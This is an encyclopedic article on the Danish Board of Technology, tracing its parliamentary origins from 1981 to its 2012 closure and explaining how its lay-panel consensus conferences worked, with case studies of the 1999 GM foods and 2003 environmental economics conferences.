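# The Danish Board of Technology and institutionalized participatory technology assessment

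## What was the Danish Board of Technology?

The Danish Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) was a public body that studied how new technologies might affect Danish society. It reported to the Danish parliament, the Folketing, and to the public, and the state funded it from 1986 to 2012. It was known abroad mainly for the consensus conference, in which a small lay panel sets questions, hears experts in public and writes an agreed report. A private foundation, called Democracy X since 2024, continues the work.

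The Board worked in technology assessment (TA), the organized study of how a technology may affect society, meant to inform public decisions. In parliamentary TA, a legislature carries out or commissions the assessment, usually through a permanent office. In participatory technology assessment (pTA), citizens or affected groups help judge the technology. A lay panel is one kind of mini-public, a group of citizens small enough to deliberate on an issue together and varied enough to reflect the public. The question of who should judge a technology on the public's behalf now also arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

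The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, compiled by EPTA, the European network of offices that serve legislatures, describes the Danish Board of Technology's aim as clarifying dilemmas and conflicts around a technology. The Board's job did not include checking whether devices worked, and its assessments did not have to make recommendations. The table's Danish entry also defines expertise broadly, to include users, consumers and lay people as well as academics. Both this broad definition and the dispute over it have a history in Danish politics.

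### From a "technology academy" to a temporary board

*Nations at ease with radical knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) traces the Board to the controversies over biotechnology and information technology in Denmark in the 1980s. Parliamentary papers show a more general concern about technology at the very start of that decade. On 30 January 1981, Lone Dybkjær and three other members of the Social Liberal Party tabled a bill for an independent "technology academy". They argued in *Forslag til Lov om et teknologiakademi* (Folketinget, 1981) that new technology was changing the structure of society and that nobody worked out the consequences beforehand. Machines could take over heavy labour, they wrote, but could also make people superfluous, and highly specialized technology could give control of important functions to the few people who understood it. The academy was to have 17 members elected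 by the Folketing, and one of its main tasks was to start a popular debate.

Dybkjær returned on 4 April 1984 with a bill for a *teknologinævn*, or technology board (Folketinget, 1984). By then, gene technology was also a matter for lawmakers. *Genteknologi og sikkerhed*, an official report on gene technology and safety, compared nine other countries' measures, reviewed existing Danish law and included a draft of a new act.

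The Social Democrats wanted a rather different body. In Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om teknologivurdering* (1985), a motion of 18 January, they asked for a council, under a ministry, that would also fund groups in society to make their own assessments. They argued that unions and employers could hardly agree every time on what to assess or how, so each side should have the means to do it separately. The motion also listed study circles, weekend courses and films as activities worth funding.

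When the chamber took up the motion, the industry minister welcomed its main aim (Folketinget, 1985), but the government parties did not support the law that followed. The Social Democrats' spokesman explained at the second reading that they had invited the parties that favoured assessment to unite behind one text (Folketinget, 1985). On 31 May 1985 opposition parties passed Dybkjær's new bill by 72 votes to 63, creating the Board under a minister whose own side had voted against it. The Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Social Liberals and the Left Socialists voted for the bill, and the Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre, the Centre Democrats, the Christian People's Party and the anti-tax Progress Party voted against it (Folketinget, 1985).

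Accounts differ on whether the Board began in 1985 or 1986. Speakers in the Folketing in 1995 said 1985, while Horst and Irwin, as well as EPTA, say 1986. The Board's founding law, Act No. 272, dates from 6 June 1985. According to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988), the Board's first three-year term began on 1 January 1986. Real work started later still because appointing the members took a long time.

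The names are also easy to confuse. The 1986 body was called the Teknologinævn, and only its 1995 successor was called Teknologirådet. The "teknologiråd" mentioned in the Social Democratic motion of 1985 was an older, separate council. It had recommended a special body for technology assessment and then received the right to name one of the Teknologinævn's 15 members. Research councils, unions, employers, local government, the consumer council and the adult education associations named ten more. The remaining four, including the chair, came from a nine-member committee of the Folketing.

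Little more than two years after the board's first term began, the minister responsible for it complained that the Folketing had created the wrong kind of institution. Bertel Haarder, the minister for education and research, told the chamber on 1 March 1988 that he had expected an expert office like the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (Folketinget 1988). He said Denmark had a hundred folk high schools and did not need a parliamentary one as well. He objected in particular to a grant of 1.2 million kroner to the environmental group NOAH, which he said had no expertise in gene technology. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, answered that the board had done the tasks the law gave it, and that Haarder himself had helped give it the job of informing the public about biotechnology.

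In a debate on 2 December 1988 on the Progress Party's bill to abolish the board, a speaker for the party put the cost of the board's public education and assessment work at 23 million kroner. The party called the board's information unreliable, though its main evidence was an editorial in an engineering weekly (Folketinget, 1988). The Social Liberal Marianne Jelved replied that part of the money went to adult education associations, which ran local study circles and picked their own speakers. By then the Social Liberals had joined the government, and the governing parties had agreed to improve the board instead of closing it. Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988) records that a committee majority supported extending the board for another year, with only the Progress Party dissenting.

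### The Act of 1995

More postponements followed. In January 1995 the research minister, Frank Jensen, proposed to end them with a permanent law. Most speakers in the parliamentary debate praised the board's work with the public, and the complaints concerned its ties to parliament (Folketinget, 1995). Elsebeth Gerner Nielsen, a Social Liberal, compared the nine-member committee to an appendix and said it had never become properly established. Henning Urup of Venstre pointed out that the minister was responsible for a board he had no authority over. Jensen's solution was to make the board a self-governing institution, outside the central administration, that neither a minister nor a parliamentary committee could instruct.

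Some on the left thought this would make the Board less independent. Kjeld Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party argued that the old board owed its standing to its place under the Folketing, which led outsiders to see it as neutral towards the ministries. Under the bill the minister would pick the chair and three others, and Bruno Jerup of the Red-Green Alliance called the result a minister's committee in all but name. Jensen promised to show the Folketing's research committee the full list of members before appointing anyone, but Rahbæk Møller still objected. His party came to support the bill only during the committee's work on it, which clarified how the Board could cooperate with the Folketing's committees. The party would have preferred the old arrangement but wanted to keep support for the Board broad. In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om Teknologirådet* (1995),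 the committee's report on the bill, only the Progress Party's member recommended rejection, arguing that taxpayers should not pay for technology assessment. In the excerpt from the third reading printed in Folketinget (1995), Jensen thanked the large majority that was about to vote for the law.

The outcome was Act No. 375 of 14 June 1995. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that later repealed it, reprints the whole text. Section 1 gives the Board four purposes:

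1. to follow technological development;
2. to carry out studies and comprehensive assessments of what technology makes possible, and of its consequences for society and the individual citizen;
3. to arrange independent technology assessment;
4. to communicate the results to the Folketing, to other political decision-makers and to the Danish population, in order to support and promote a popular (*folkelig*) debate on technology.

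Under the Act, the Board chose its own methods, with emphasis on those that involve "individual representatives of the population" directly in the assessments. This clause put participation into Danish law as a preference, but the Act did not require the Board to hold any consensus conferences.

A board of governors, with a chair and 10 members, ran the institution. The minister appointed all 11 for three years, renewable once, and chose the chair and three members freely. Outside bodies nominated the other seven: the adult education associations, two union confederations, the employers' confederation, the business development council, local government and the research councils. Members of the Folketing could not sit on the board of governors, as had been the case under the 1985 law. Because the nine-member committee no longer existed, this ban left them with no formal role in running the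 institution.

A council of up to 50 representatives worked alongside the board. Its members represented many organizations, including the bankers' association, the agricultural council, the cancer society, a nature conservation society and the youth council. The ministry could add up to nine people with knowledge of technology or an interest in it. The council met twice a year to debate, suggest projects and discuss finished ones. It had no vote on the programme, although Jerup had wanted it to have one.

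The governors set the agenda. The Folketing and the government could propose topics but not impose them. The Board reported to the Folketing and the public once a year, while the minister supervised its administration and the national audit office checked its accounts.

The Act left the size of the Board's grant to each year's Finance Act. A majority in the Folketing could therefore leave the Board without money in any annual budget, although it could not tell the Board what to study. The notes to the bill earmarked about a third of the budget for public education, and Jensen told the committee that 10 million kroner had been set aside. In 2011, after sixteen years of rising prices, the grant was 10.5 million kroner.

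### "Folkelig" debate and the layperson

The closest English word to *folkelig*, in the fourth purpose, is "popular", but *folkelig* lacks the condescension that "popular" can carry. Horst and Irwin connect the term with N.F.S. Grundtvig (1783–1872), a priest, poet and politician who wanted the Danes to become a people through shared history, language and conversation. He wrote in one of his songs that the sun rises with the farmer and not at all with the learned. He devised the folk high school as a place where "the living word" of dialogue would replace one-way teaching and what he regarded as the dead knowledge of the universities.

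In Horst and Irwin's reconstruction, the argument for involving laypeople starts from the idea that decisions about a technology are decisions about how to live together, and so require a view of the common good. Experts, the argument goes, see the matter from the field they owe allegiance to, while ordinary people have practical knowledge of community life and no field to defend, so they can consider the whole. Left-wing critics of science took up this reasoning from the late 1960s and presented laypeople as the only unbiased parties to a dispute over technology. On this view, a citizen who questions a geneticist is contributing knowledge the geneticist lacks, not just seeking information.

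Horst and Irwin use Grundtvig as shorthand for a large network of influences and do not claim that he changed the country single-handed. EPTA's account of the founding expectations includes a more recent source, the action research of the late 1970s and early 1980s, in which social scientists worked with the people they studied. Still, the parliamentary record gives the cultural explanation of the Board fair support. The 1981 bill called for popular debate, and the Act of 1995 made it a statutory purpose. But the tradition did not require a state body. Speaking as "a folk high school man", Haarder said that Denmark already had plenty of places for this kind of conversation.

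The tradition also had weaknesses as a foundation for the Board. It assumes a people with a common culture, and Horst and Irwin note that this idea of consensus can seem exclusionary to people from other backgrounds. Distrust of experts could also be directed at the Board. At New Year 2002, Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen attacked a "tyranny of experts" that he said threatened free *folkelig* debate. Three weeks later, his government issued a list of bodies to close, which originally included the Board.

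### Chronology

The later dates below come mainly from the network's country page, EPTA's *Denmark*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1986 | The first three-year term of the Teknologinævn begins under Act No. 272 of 6 June 1985. |
| 1988–1994 | The Folketing repeatedly postpones its review of the temporary law. |
| 1 August 1995 | Act No. 375 takes effect, and the permanent, self-governing Teknologirådet replaces the Teknologinævn. |
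| 2002 | A new government proposes to close the Board, which survives with less money. |
| 15 November 2011 | All parties in the Folketing agree to end the grant. |
| 20 June 2012 | The public Board closes and a private non-profit foundation takes over its work. |
| 2017 | The Foundation, until then a full member of EPTA, becomes an associate member. |
| 2023 | The Foundation buys and merges with DeltagerDanmark ("Participation Denmark"). |
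| 2024 | The Foundation changes its name to Democracy X. |

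## How does a consensus conference work?

The consensus conference began as a meeting of medical experts. In 1976 the US Congress became alarmed at rapidly rising health care costs, according to *The issue of framing and consensus conferences* (2001). The National Institutes of Health, the federal agency for medical research, responded with the consensus development conference, which panels of experts used from 1977 to assess medical technologies. Participedia's *Participatory Consensus Conferences* (2010), an entry in an open online database of public participation, instead credits the American model to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which seems to be a mistake.

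When the Board took up the format in the late 1980s, it put lay citizens on the panel and had experts serve as witnesses. Hendriks (2005) writes in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* that this change was meant to give policymakers a better understanding of the social setting of new technologies and to stimulate informed public debate. Unlike a panel of doctors judging whether a treatment works, the Danish panels had to judge on what terms people wanted to live with a technology, and the Board thought this required people without a professional stake in the answer.

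The citizens also gained control of the agenda. A Danish lay panel sets its own questions, chooses whom to hear and writes its own text. In the planning cell, a German format from the early 1970s, groups of about 25 citizens also hear speakers over four days, but the commissioning body and the organizers fix the topics and speakers beforehand, and the organizers later merge the groups' answers into one report.

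### Choosing a subject

Each year the Board asked members of parliament, organizations, businesses and citizens for ideas. Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*, a case study from about 2002 that draws on an interview with a Board project manager, describes how the Board then selected projects. The governors cut well over 100 suggestions to 20. The staff wrote a two-page report on each, covering what others were already doing on the subject and whether any of the Board's methods would help. The governors then chose six or seven of the 20 as projects for the following year. For 2002, they chose six from 172 suggestions.

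Only one or two projects a year became consensus conferences. According to Hendriks, the Board found that the method worked best when a subject was topical, controversial and clearly delimited, involved a lot of expert knowledge, and raised unresolved issues of attitudes, applications and regulation. Road pricing fits this description fairly well. The method is poorly suited to a question with a purely technical answer, because a lay panel would have little to add.

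The Board's governors normally chose its projects in a yearly selection. Members of parliament sometimes asked for a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue, as the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences* describes, but Heierbacher reports that parliament did not usually initiate the Board's projects.

### The planning group and the lay panel

For each conference the Board assembled a planning group, which some accounts call an advisory or oversight committee. The group supervised the recruitment of citizens and the briefing material, and it compiled the list of possible speakers. Accounts differ on who its members were. *Consensus Conferences* describes them as experts and stakeholders from the full spectrum of opinion, so that opponents check one another. Hendriks lists academics, practitioners of public participation and the least partial experts on the issue,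 with stakeholders only in some cases. She warns that including stakeholders makes the procedure more vulnerable to partisan interests, but adds that groups that help plan a conference tend to feel some responsibility for it.

According to Participedia, the Board invited a random sample of 2,000 people, and anyone who wanted to take part had to reply with a letter about themselves and their motives. This left 120 to 150 applicants of varied backgrounds. From these, the Board chose a panel of 14, mixed in age, gender, occupation, education and place of residence. Panel members typically had no special knowledge of the subject and no substantial ties to the interest groups in the dispute. They received a stipend to cover their costs.

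On these figures, between 6 and 7.5 percent of the people invited became candidates, and the Board chose roughly one candidate in ten. Although the invitations went to a random sample, the panel was made up of volunteers willing to write a letter and give up eight days. Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, acknowledge that every mini-public involves some self-selection, since citizens must agree to take part and many decline. They distinguish this from open meetings, which rely entirely on self-selection and are likely to attract only strong partisans.

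Sources put the panel's size at 10 to 25, 12 to 16, or 15 members. The lower figures are closer to Danish practice. Both the 1999 panel on genetically modified foods and the panel described in Participedia's *Consensus Conference on Chemical Substances in Food and the Environment* (2020) had 14 members. A group that small cannot be a statistically representative sample of the Danish population, and the Board aimed for diversity instead.

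### Two preparatory weekends

The panel met for two weekends before the public conference. Its members first received written material on the technology and its probable social, economic, political and ethical implications. They spent the first weekend getting to know one another and the procedure, discussing the material and raising their own concerns. *Consensus Conferences* contrasts this with a focus group, where participants react to issues the sponsor has chosen.

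On the second weekend, the panel turned its concerns into the key questions for the conference. It also chose the speakers, both experts and representatives of interest groups, from a list that the planning group had compiled. According to Participedia, the experts had to be open-minded and good communicators, which narrowed the choice further. Scholars dispute how far experts and organizers could steer a panel in this way.

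Facilitators worked with the panel throughout. Hendriks says they should be impartial and, like the citizens, not experts in the subject. They mainly helped the group deliberate, but they also had to make sure speakers kept to the rules and answered the questions. Some conferences split the work between a facilitator for the panel and a chairperson for the proceedings.

### The public conference

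The conference itself was open to an audience and the press. Hendriks mentions audiences of 50 to 100 people and venues of public significance, such as parliaments. The Board sometimes chose less formal venues, such as Det Ny Teater, a Copenhagen theatre. *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (Danish Board of Technology, 1995) describes the event held there, where the lay panel was to assess the prospects of gene therapy and say whether Denmark should allow it.

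Participedia gives a day-by-day plan for the four-day version:

1. On the first day, the experts present their answers to the panel's questions.
2. On the second day, the panel puts clarifying questions and discusses the answers with the experts and the audience. It then withdraws and begins to write.
3. On the third day, the panel finishes its conclusions and recommendations.
4. On the morning of the fourth day, the panel reads the document aloud to the experts, the audience and the press.

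Other accounts divide the time differently. Hendriks gives the speakers two full days, during which the panel occasionally retreats to clear up misunderstandings and prepare more questions. Writing and presentation take up the other two. Involve's *Consensus conference*, a guide to the method from a British participation charity, says that the conference usually lasts three days. Three Danish conferences, two in 1995 and one in 1999, all ran from a Friday to a Monday, so the Board was using four days by the mid-1990s. Some foreign versions, including the Australian conference of 1999, lasted three days.

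A shorter conference leaves the panel less time to write its policy document. In the format *Consensus Conferences* describes, the experts take up a single day. The panel withdraws straight after questioning them and often works into the early hours of the morning. This is demanding, particularly because every member has to be able to endorse the document. The members have to reach a common position by talking, even when it is late and they are tired. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the format, the consensus does not come from a majority vote or a negotiation.

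Before the panel published its report, the experts could check it for remaining technical errors, but they could not comment on the recommendations. Hendriks describes a looser rule in some conferences, where the speakers have a right to reply and the citizens may then revise their text. In both cases, the citizens decide the final wording.

The panel presented the report at a press conference, and the Board passed it on to parliament. For the gene therapy conference, the Board printed the panel's final document with the experts' papers, so readers could compare the panel's conclusions with what it had heard. Goodin and Dryzek write that people expected parliament and the parties to respond explicitly to a report, although no law required them to.

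The Board then organized local debates on the same subject. It also funded local educational events and supplied material with arguments from all sides, along with lists of speakers, literature and films. These debates reached people who had never heard of the lay panel, and they came closer than any other part of the method to the *folkelig* debate in the Board's statute.

### Calendar and cost

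The citizens met for eight days over about three months, first on two weekends and then at the four-day conference. Hendriks estimates that organizers need between six and 18 months to prepare a conference, depending on its complexity, so the Board had to choose a subject long before it could know when parliament would take it up. Heierbacher notes that the Board's reports often seemed to come too early, years before parliament considered an issue, or too late, a few months after it had decided.

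Hendriks puts the cost of one conference, including the preparatory weekends, at between $70,000 and $200,000, depending on travel and accommodation. This range is not specific to Denmark. Around 2002 the Board received about 13 million kroner ($1.7 million) a year and spent a third of it on technology assessment. A single conference would have used between an eighth and a little over a third of that share, which helps explain why the Board held only one or two a year.

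### The 1999 conference on genetically modified foods

*Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares the consensus conferences on food biotechnology that Denmark, Canada and Australia each held in March 1999. The Danish conference ran from 12 to 15 March. According to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020), its panel of 14 citizens, drawn from a stratified random sample, worked with written briefing material, expert presentations and professional facilitators. Their task was to give an opinion on the regulation and ethics of genetically modified foods.

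The panel's conclusions address whether the foods are safe, who checks their safety, whether shoppers can know what they are buying, who will control the technology, and whether it brings any benefit.

On safety, the panel opposed a complete ban but wanted very strict regulation. It said the authorities should approve trials and production only under severe rules for risk evaluation, with effective controls covering effects on health and the environment. It also wanted consumers to have full information, and rules for companies that would prevent monopolies and give developing countries good access to genetically modified plants.

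The panel also recommended more public money for research, so that the authorities that approve and control these products would be as competent as the manufacturers. The citizens had noticed that a regulator who knows less than the applicant can do little with strict rules.

The panel thought that genetically modified foods offered few or no direct advantages at the time, but it did not rule out that advantages would emerge as the technology developed. The whole text, the Danish Board of Technology's *Final document of the Consensus Conference on Genetically-Modified Foods* (1999), takes up 11 pages when printed.

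The conference was unusually well timed. On 25 March, ten days after it ended, the Folketing debated a motion from the left-wing Red-Green Alliance for an immediate ban on approving genetically modified crops and foods. The party had tabled the motion on 4 February, before the panel met, so the conference did not cause the debate. The record, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om sikring af muligheden for et gensplejsningsfrit landbrug* (1999), shows that the environment minister, Svend Auken, referred to the conference twice.

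Auken first called the conference the latest example of the population's interest in the subject and said it showed that people had a very nuanced view of the technology. He said the lay panel had stressed in its report that society should use the possibilities of biotechnology responsibly. At the end of his speech, he cited the conference again, together with a discussion paper from his own party, the Social Democrats, as a reason to be critical and very cautious about marketing permits. He then rejected the motion. His speech was broadly faithful to the panel, which had also opposed a complete ban, but he left out its doubts about whether the foods had any present advantages.

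The panel's report supported a position that Auken and the government already held. In December 1998 Auken had asked the other EU countries for a three-year moratorium on importing and marketing genetically modified organisms, but neither the Commission nor any other member state had backed him. He had also agreed with the interested parties in Denmark that they would not use the technology in 1999.

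No other speaker mentioned the conference, even when their arguments were close to the panel's. Jens Kirk of Venstre, which was more favourable to the technology, warned against monopolies. Margot Torp, the Social Democrats' spokesperson, presented her party's paper, which called for more independent research into risks and for public authorities with expertise to match business. The second demand is almost the same as the panel's, but the paper and the lay report appeared at nearly the same time, so we cannot tell whether one influenced the other or both picked up an idea already in circulation.

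Labelling came up on 23 April, in a debate on a motion from the Socialist People's Party. In Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om mærkning af gensplejsede fødevarer* (1999), the food minister, Henrik Dam Kristensen, argued that consumers should be told when a food came from genetically modified raw materials, even if no test could detect the difference. He refused to extend this to meat and milk from animals that had eaten modified feed, because he thought nobody could enforce it credibly. In his opening speech, he acknowledged considerable popular resistance to the foods but did not mention the lay panel. The panel's call for full information would have suited both sides, since they disagreed about how much information counted as full.

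Participedia has no information on how the recommendations entered policy. The debates suggest their immediate uptake was modest. One minister used the report, mostly accurately, to defend his existing policy.

### The series and its end

Hendriks counts at least 22 subjects covered by Danish conferences since the method was first tried in 1987. Conferences with known years include those listed below. *Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) examines expert influence in the last one listed.

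| Year | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Gene technology in industry and agriculture |
| 1989 | Food irradiation |
| 1990 | Air pollution |
| 1993 | Infertility |
| 1995 | Chemical substances in food and the environment |
| 1995 | Gene therapy |
| 1997 | Teleworking |
| 1999 | Genetically modified foods |
| 2000 | Electronic surveillance |
| 2002 | Road pricing |
| 2003 | Environmental economics |

Heierbacher adds conferences on educational technology, electronic identity cards and the future of the private car, and *Consensus Conferences* adds the human genome project and transgenic animals. Six of these 16 subjects concern genes or human reproduction, but the range is wide, and some subjects, such as road pricing and the private car, did not involve particularly new technology.

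The Board appears to have stopped holding consensus conferences after about 2005, well before it lost its grant. Participedia's total for 1987 to 2011 is "more than 20", no higher than the count Hendriks gave in 2005. Both counts may have missed a late conference, but one or two a year would have added at least six. So the Board's best-known method had largely fallen out of use in Denmark while other countries were still copying it.

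### Scenario workshops and other methods

A consensus conference was one of the methods the Board could choose for a project. For each project, the staff wrote a plan proposing a method, the groups to reach, a timetable and a budget, and the governors approved the plan.

The main participatory alternative was the scenario workshop. Andersen and Jæger (2001) explain in *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* that it starts from a problem people already recognize and looks for solutions, whereas most consensus conferences deal with how society should use and regulate a technology. This made the workshop suitable for local planning. Danish law already required local authorities to hold a hearing among citizens on their plans, and a workshop could involve people before a plan was finished.

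The citizens' role differs too. In a consensus conference, they question the experts and then withdraw to reach their own judgment. *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen and Jæger, 1999) describes workshops in which citizens pool their knowledge with the other parties involved, agree on a shared picture of the future and plan how to reach it. According to Participedia, the organizers usually sort participants into four role groups, depending on the topic, and present them with four stories about how things might develop. Finding the right participants can take several months, because the organizers need to know the region and its key players.

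The workshop brings together people who can carry out a plan, but they don't provide the independent view of citizens without a stake. The consensus conference protects that independence, but politicians who took no part in writing its report must then decide whether to act on it. Andersen, whom Heierbacher interviewed, was a project manager at the Board, so her account reflects how its staff understood the choice between the two methods.

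The Board also had other methods. To get an overview of a field, it could set up an interdisciplinary working group of experts, often including people who disagreed with one another. It once organized a role play in which stakeholder groups worked through choices about energy consumption. It also used opinion polls, questionnaires, citizen hearings in local communities and future search conferences, in which participants plan for a shared future.

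The most practical tool for parliament was the public hearing, which the Board had arranged for parliamentary committees since 1995. A hearing brought experts, without a lay panel, before the politicians for half a day or a day. The Board could organize one with a month or two of notice, so politicians got answers when they had questions. Heierbacher found that members of parliament were getting more used to this option.

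## Whose judgement does a lay panel's report express?

Unlike a hearing, a consensus conference is useful to politicians only if the citizens on the panel can follow the experts and reach their own conclusions. Hendriks interviewed more than 70 people active in policy and found that some technocrats and other elites doubted that lay citizens could understand complex material. Some also questioned the citizens' authority and asked whom they represented.

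### Evidence on competence

Researchers who evaluated lay panels have mostly found them competent. Leonhard Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, draws on evaluations from the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway and Germany. He concludes that lay people can deal with expert knowledge rationally and use it to reach a position on ethical questions. Some panel members changed their attitudes during the process and others did not. He admits that much of this research came from people working in technology assessment, who may have blind spots about their own methods. *Beyond Engagement Exercises* similarly notes that in the United States, political or intellectual elites typically organize such events and often assess them too.

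In *Effects of participation*, a Dutch evaluation of a consensus conference on human genetics research, Mayer, de Vries and Geurts (1996) used a quasi-experimental design, which looks for the effects of an event without assigning people to groups at random. Guston (1998) reports in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* that they showed that both the panel and the audience learned from the process.

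Guston studied a panel of 15 that met near Boston in April 1997 to discuss telecommunications and democracy. Seven to nine months later, his graduate students interviewed 37 people by telephone, including 14 of the panel members. Nine of the 14 said they had learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications, 12 said they had a different or better understanding of the technological issues facing the country, and all 14 said they had followed the subject since. Guston relied on the members' own accounts and did not test their knowledge or compare them with people who had not taken part.

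The interviews also show how hard it can be to tell a misunderstanding from a disagreement. One member of the steering committee gathered from the experts that no evidence showed computers in schools improved learning, and concluded that wiring every school would waste money, but the panel favoured doing so. Guston points out that the citizens may have understood the same facts but applied a different test of value or standard of evidence.

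A larger American exercise, in which 74 citizens at six sites deliberated on technologies for human enhancement in March 2008, measured participants' opinions before and after. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent, according to NC State's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*. Participedia reports that the share with no opinion fell from 55 to 3 percent. The two starting figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they presumably come from different questions. Both sets of figures show that participants' views changed, but not that they understood the material better.

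Together, these evaluations provide strong evidence that lay people can cope with technical subjects, but less evidence about how a panel chooses between experts who disagree.

### The 2003 conference on environmental economics

In May 2003 the Board held a conference on environmental economics, a discipline rather than a technology. Environmental economists try to put a money value on nature and pollution so that governments can weigh the costs of a measure against its benefits. The government that took office in 2001 had promised "more environment for money", and in 2002 it created an Institute for Environmental Assessment, which relied largely on this kind of analysis. Environmental scientists and left-of-centre politicians became more suspicious when the controversial statistician Bjørn Lomborg was chosen as its director.

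Blok sat in the audience at the conference, analysed its documents and interviewed the Board's project coordinator by telephone in April 2004. He had no access to the citizens' private discussions, of which no records exist, so he inferred from their final report which experts they had believed. That inference is reasonable where the report repeats an expert's argument, but it cannot show what the panel considered and dropped.

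Nine of the nineteen experts who took part were economists, and seven of those specialized in environmental economics. The others were three natural scientists, three political scientists, a politician, an environmental sociologist, and representatives of the Ethical Council and a nature conservation organization. None of them represented ecological economics, a rival school that treats the economy as part of nature, although several ecological economists worked in Denmark.

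The economists owed some of their authority to the way the panel divided its questions. It had put those on ethics and culture in a separate block, so economists mostly answered the technical questions and other experts dealt with values. This made the method look like a neutral tool with some gaps in its data, and values look like something politicians would add later. Several of the method's supporters blamed the uncertainties on imperfect natural science. One economist argued that even a very uncertain number was better than none when a decision had to take the environment into account.

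In Blok's account, two experts did most to upset this arrangement. A natural scientist with an international reputation spoke about dangers nobody had yet thought of, which better data on known risks would not reveal. He also stressed the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against a serious danger before they have full proof of it. The environmental sociologist had experience with the surveys economists use to find out what people would pay to protect something. She objected that such surveys address people as consumers and ignore their views as citizens.

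The sociologist also proposed a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At 3 percent, a benefit of 100 kroner in fifty years counts as about 23 kroner today, and at 6 percent as about 5 kroner. She knew a rate of zero would wreck the economists' calculations. But the proposal forced them to debate the right rate in front of the panel, which could then see how much they disagreed.

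The citizens accepted environmental economics as a useful practical tool, with conditions. They summed up their view as "money isn't everything—our environment is precious". They wanted analysts to state uncertainties publicly, and experts from fields such as sociology, psychology and medicine to help design and check the studies. They thought politicians, not economists, should set the goals and deal with the ethics. The panel also noted that the economists disagreed about the discount rate, and wanted them to settle on a common one because it feared manipulation.

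Some of the sociologist's points reappear in the report almost word for word. The representatives of the Ethical Council and the conservation organization made less of an impression, and Blok thought their remarks were so vague that others could easily dismiss them. He attributes the difference to technical credibility, since the successful critics could talk about values and also knew the economists' methods. According to the project coordinator, panel members lost some respect for the economists because of their "inability to listen" to the citizens' concerns. In an informal survey afterwards, some economists complained that the citizens would not listen.

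Blok concluded that a consensus conference is also an "expert dissent conference". It is useful because experts have to defend their assumptions in public, and citizens need to see them disagree to judge their claims. He thought the Board's talk of free consensus-building hid the struggle over whom to believe. He advised organizers to keep the initial framing open, to look for experts who combine technical and ethical knowledge, and to let panels question where facts end and values begin.

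His evidence supports most of this, although he acknowledges that his account is not neutral about environmental economics. The citizens did not defer to the discipline with the most seats, and they seem to have decided for themselves whom to believe. But they took much of their criticism from two of the 19 experts, and with a less skilful sociologist they might have written a milder report.

A panel benefits from questioning the experts as a group. The Boston panel could not do this because many of its speakers were unable to stay for the whole conference. Sclove, one of the organizers, regrets this in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, explaining that joint questioning lets citizens play experts off against one another.

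### Learning from experts or deferring to them

Some critics regard this kind of borrowing as a loss because they think citizens arrive with an authentic perspective and experts talk them out of it. Hennen replies that "layperson" and "expert" are complementary roles, so a lay view of a technology can only form in response to what experts know. The most "authentic" view in the critics' sense would belong to someone who knew nothing about the technology and depended on experts completely. Experts have not necessarily distorted a citizen's view if the citizen drops a prejudice after hearing the evidence. He adds that people with no commitment to either scientists or activists can act as an independent jury.

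This is a good answer to the idea that an uninformed opinion is the genuine one. But it gives no way to tell a citizen the experts persuaded from one they intimidated, and Hennen concedes that researchers need to know more about how lay people reason. The 2003 conference is reassuring on this point because its experts openly disagreed. A panel whose experts all shared an assumption would be much less likely to notice it.

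### Who sets the frame?

Organizers make many choices before the citizens arrive. Hennen accepts that they can steer a panel through the design of the procedure, the selection of participants and topics, and the moderation. Guston notes that in Boston, six of the 12 steering committee members were also among the 16 experts. Hendriks reports that citizens struggle to choose their speakers and that organizers usually help them.

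The Board framed its 2003 conference in this way. It wanted to avoid a quarrel for or against environmental economics, so it asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses. Its briefing material opened with the assumption that the method would gain influence. The citizens could still have rejected the method, but Blok thinks the framing helps explain why they answered "yes, but".

Hennen answers the charge of manipulation with an analogy to science. Scientific fraud is known to occur, yet few people conclude that peer review is useless. Participation has its own rules of good practice, and an institution committed to independence is more likely to follow them than a contractor hired by a ministry. Such independence helps prevent deliberate manipulation, but it does not settle the 2003 case. The Board was independent, and Blok does not accuse it of bias. Its frame came from the political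 situation, in which rejecting the method outright looked naive.

Scheufele (2011), in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, argues that there is no neutral way to present an issue. He attributes the opposite belief to Blok, which is a little unfair, since Blok only asked organizers to keep the issue as open as possible and subject to challenge. Scheufele's preferred remedy, a debate with many competing frames, is not very different from Blok's.

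Citizens can also resist the organizers. Hendriks describes a planning cell on sewage sludge in New Jersey in 1988 and 1989 whose participants came to distrust the outside body running it, rejected the organizers and facilitators, and wrote their own report. Danish panels had a gentler safeguard because they wrote the conference questions themselves.

### What agreement can hide

Other critics object to consensus itself. In Horst and Irwin's summary, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that conflict is unavoidable in democratic politics and that seeking consensus is an attempt to deny it. Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who study the relations between science and society, asked in 2007 why agreement should be more useful to policymakers than knowing where people disagree.

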